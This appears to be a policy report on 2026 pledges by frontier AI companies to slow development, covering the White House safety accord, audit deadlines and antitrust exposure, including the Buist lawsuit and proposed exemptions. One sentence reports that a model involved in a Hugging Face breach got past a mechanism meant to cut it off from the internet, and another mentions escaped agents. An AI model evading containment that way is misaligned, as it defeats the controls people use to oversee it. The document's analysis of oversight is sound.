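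Outsiders can check both of Altman's specific promises. OpenAI has so far given evaluators less access than Anthropic has. By staying private, OpenAI avoids public shareholders who might press it to move faster, but it can still raise money to compete. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

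The promise to pace development is hard to verify. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the company could otherwise go, so its rivals would see a steady run of better models whether it cut its speed by a third or not at all.

The endorsements also did not include Meta, an important competitor, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta could gain customers and staff while the others held back, which gives them less reason to slow down.

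### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September brought Meta into an agreement, but not one about speed. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it together with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

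1. Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

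According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, nothing in the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, and several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. A company has no reason to defect from terms that require little more than it already does, so the accord is easy to keep but may change little. Outside audits and board oversight could still be useful because existing controls sometimes fail. The model behind the Hugging Face breach, for example, had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the internet.

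Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, saw it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Basu summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

Voters could in principle provide some of the pressure the accord lacks. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But on the day he signed the accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

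The government has kept some of its other dealings with the companies private. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the government refused to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only a select group of companies, which could choose whether to take part, would know the details, so the public cannot tell whether a company has met the terms.

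In October, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A government's threat is more credible than a rival's because the government loses little by carrying it out. But the threat can deter companies only if they know what the penalty would be.

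### The Paris Call and the December deadlines

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

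The promise on testing is too vague to break, because a company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because if one signatory concealed a serious incident and the others later learned of it, they would know that it had broken the promise.

The White House accord had no dates either until 3 December, when the six companies met members of the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed. Some of these steps would be much easier for an outsider to check than others:

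| Deadline | What each company is to do | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company gives details |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
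| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The dates are an improvement, because a company that has not announced a roadmap by 1 January will clearly have missed a deadline. The wording on the board review is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" hold the meeting, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its promise.

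The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the "critical areas" the controls are meant to cover remain undefined and that the accord has no clear penalties for a missed deadline. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which could help the companies learn about one another's progress if it passes the information on.

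### Has any company slowed down since September?

As of early December 2026, no clear public evidence showed that any frontier developer had slowed down since its leader endorsed a slower pace. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and by early December OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 was also on the market.

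These releases don't prove that the companies ignored their promises. Developers may have begun training some of the models before September, and a slowdown in training would take months to affect releases. Altman had also said that progress would still be rapid. By his account, pacing consists of safety measures that take time, such as monitoring. OpenAI reported in October that it had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement-learning run (a kind of training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This monitoring is a real safety measure, but OpenAI did not show how much it slowed the company down.

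OpenAI's partial pause in August is the clearest one known, but it came before the September promises. OpenAI was responding to its own accident, so the pause is weak evidence that rivals can slow down together.

Spending shows no sign of restraint either. According to Basu, Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fortune reported in November that the company had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It could use that computing power for safety research or for serving customers, so the figure does not show how fast it will develop new models. But large fixed payments could make restraint harder to sustain, as interest payments seem to have done in some cartels.

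A company's promise to slow development can be tested only if the company publishes a baseline in advance, such as the computing power it plans to use for its next model and the earliest date it would begin training. An evaluator could then compare the plan with what the company did. None of the agreements signed since September requires such a baseline.

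## Does competition law let rivals slow down together?

A published baseline would let developers check one another's slowdown, but it would also help a court work out what the slowdown had cost their customers. Most of the measures that sustain restraint in the models carry legal risk too. Rivals must talk, agree on limits, watch one another and punish cheats. Cartel members do the same, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists partly to stop them.

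### What does American law forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the companies involved, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

The ban covers only agreements. If Google delays a model because it fears an accident, and OpenAI then delays its own because Google is no longer pressing it, that is parallel conduct, which is legal even if each company foresaw the other's move. But an agreement doesn't have to be written or even explicit. Courts can infer one if companies change course together in a way that would have made no sense for any of them alone. Restraint in a one-off prisoner's dilemma fits that description, but in a stag hunt a developer has an innocent explanation for matching a careful rival, because doing so is in its own interest.

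Offering to collude can be legally risky even if nobody accepts. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, accused the advertising company Valassis of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis had told investors that it would end a price war if the rival did the same, and it settled the case. An AI developer's public pledge to slow down if others do has much the same form.

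If there is an agreement, its legality depends on its content. Courts condemn a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output without asking whether it was reasonable. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, comparing the harm to competition with the benefits. Safety standards usually fall into this second group. A rule that every model must pass a certain test before release still lets each company try to pass it as fast as possible, but an agreement not to train a larger model before June limits progress itself, as the second step of Amodei's plan would. Such a limit can be challenged even if it doesn't mention prices. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced smog, and they too settled.

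Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing AI safety against a loss of competition. Developers would then have to show that their agreement helps competition, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust.

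### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs, who are from Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

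*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

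The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's written statement that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as evidence that the companies knew their coordination was legally risky. They say no such waiver exists. They cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. Soon after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If a court accepts the plaintiffs' argument, companies will have less reason to ask for permission openly.

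The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, so rivals take less legal risk by jointly asking for a binding limit on the pace of AI development than by agreeing on one themselves.

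The case has clear weaknesses. Musk, for one, promised nothing in his reply. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they got worse models than competition would have given them, and there is no clear public evidence that any of the four companies has slowed down. Their best defence may therefore be that they haven't slowed down, even though they said it was necessary.

The case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). The court had not certified a class, so other subscribers had nothing to claim.

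### The exemption that the companies wanted

Members of Congress had proposed an exemption before Amodei's essay. In June, Representative Latta of Ohio offered one as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a similar proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

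The Senate bill would let companies exchange information about certain AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, subject to several conditions:

- The agreement must exist only to reduce one of the listed risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms. No more than an "insubstantial part" of it may serve another purpose.
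- Before they start, the companies must tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a slowdown that is likely to increase the overall risk, as it might if a less careful developer took the lead.

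The House version would require notice to the FTC as well. It would exempt exchanges of information and assistance that help companies coordinate a delay, while the Senate bill covers the agreement itself. Either exemption would make a pact legal, but neither would give anyone the power to punish a company that broke it. Members might not even be allowed to penalize a cheat jointly, such as by cutting it off from shared research. The notice would be secret under both versions, so customers and developers outside the pact could not check whether members had kept to it.

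The senators presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The list of key provisions in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) does not mention slowing AI down, so the bill's wide support, from Google to the Heritage Foundation, does not amount to support for a slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. None of these proposals had become law when the subscribers sued.

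The administration was hostile to the companies' request. On 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set AI policy. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Moat-digging means building barriers that keep competitors out.

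### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The suspicion has a sound economic basis. In the careful-or-fast game, two careful developers earn 10 each and two fast ones earn 8 each, even when speed carries no risk. Rivals can therefore gain from a joint slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, because they spend less on outdoing one another. A regulator can infer little about the danger from their enthusiasm for a pact.

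Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require. Such rules also burden small companies more. An audit that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% from one that brings in $100 million. One of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

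A slower pace gives followers time to catch up, so it does not protect the leaders by itself. It does protect them if they also keep followers from catching up, for example by making distillation harder, and the Senate bill would let them cooperate on that too. Combining a slowdown with such measures would help it last, but can also make it more harmful to competition.

Supporters of an exemption reply that the worst dangers will not stay within one company. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even one of the Chamber's experts who opposes an exemption accepts that not having one may deter useful cooperation.

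Opponents of an antitrust exemption think the companies can do enough without one. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Lina Khan calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to step in (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

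Each side has a point about a different kind of cooperation. Companies can compare test methods or warn one another about an escaped agent without an exemption from competition law. They probably need an exemption, or a law that sets the pace for them, to agree on how fast to develop AI without legal risk.

### What can developers do already?

Any developer can legally slow down on its own, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Developers can also share accident reports and testing methods with fairly little legal risk if they leave out prices, release dates and plans for future products. Detailed progress reports from embedded evaluators would shorten the monitoring lag, but rivals should not exchange that kind of information. Yes-or-no reports from an independent evaluator would reduce this problem.

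A standards body is legally fairly safe if it lets any company join, bases its rules on technical evidence, and leaves members free to compete. Punishing members is riskier. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of fashion designers that had inspected its members, fined those who broke its rules, and organised boycotts of shops that sold copied designs. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same objection if it told members to stop dealing with a company it had expelled.

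The government could also convene the talks. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General has to approve each agreement, so this route depends on an administration that wants a slowdown. Informal encouragement, such as President Trump's signature on the September accord, gives the companies no immunity.

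Most of the Chamber's experts reject an exemption but would welcome guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert asks for prompt replies, which matter when models improve every few months. Neither kind of reply stops private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

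An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit technical development, as well as looser coordination that falls short of an agreement. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. But the article allows an agreement that brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999, the Commission let washing machine manufacturers jointly stop making their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. AI developers could make a similar case for safety, though they would have to prove the benefit.

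### How does legal risk affect an agreement?

Liability makes an agreement more expensive to keep. Suppose that in the careful-or-fast game at *p* = 0.1, a slowdown costs each developer's subscribers 1 a year, and a court would triple that. A developer faces the expected cost in every year of the agreement, including a year in which it cheats, but not after the agreement collapses. If that cost is *f*, the condition for keeping the agreement becomes

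δ ≥ 2.6/(6.12 − *f*).

| Chance of losing in court | Expected cost per year (*f*) | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.42 |
| One in three | 1 | 0.51 |
| Two in three | 2 | 0.63 |
| Certain | 3 | 0.83 |

If the cost exceeds 3.52, the agreement is worth less than an open race and cannot last, however patient the developers are. A single company's cost could be well above its share of the damage, because each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for all of it. A developer that never joins faces no such cost, so the law adds to the advantage that free riders already have. Meta, which did not endorse the slowdown, is not a defendant in *Buist*.

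Developers can reduce this risk most easily by coordinating without talking. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest pacing equilibrium, each firm responds only to how far ahead the other is, so neither has to promise anything. But companies that don't talk cannot agree on what counts as a breach, and they have to judge one another by the models they release. In the earlier example with warning signs, suppose the chance of a sign in a year of cheating fell from 50% to 30% because the developers no longer shared an evaluator. They would spend about 50% of their time racing instead of 23%, even if nobody cheated. Hiring a common evaluator would reduce those false alarms, but the evaluator's contract and reports could become evidence of an agreement.
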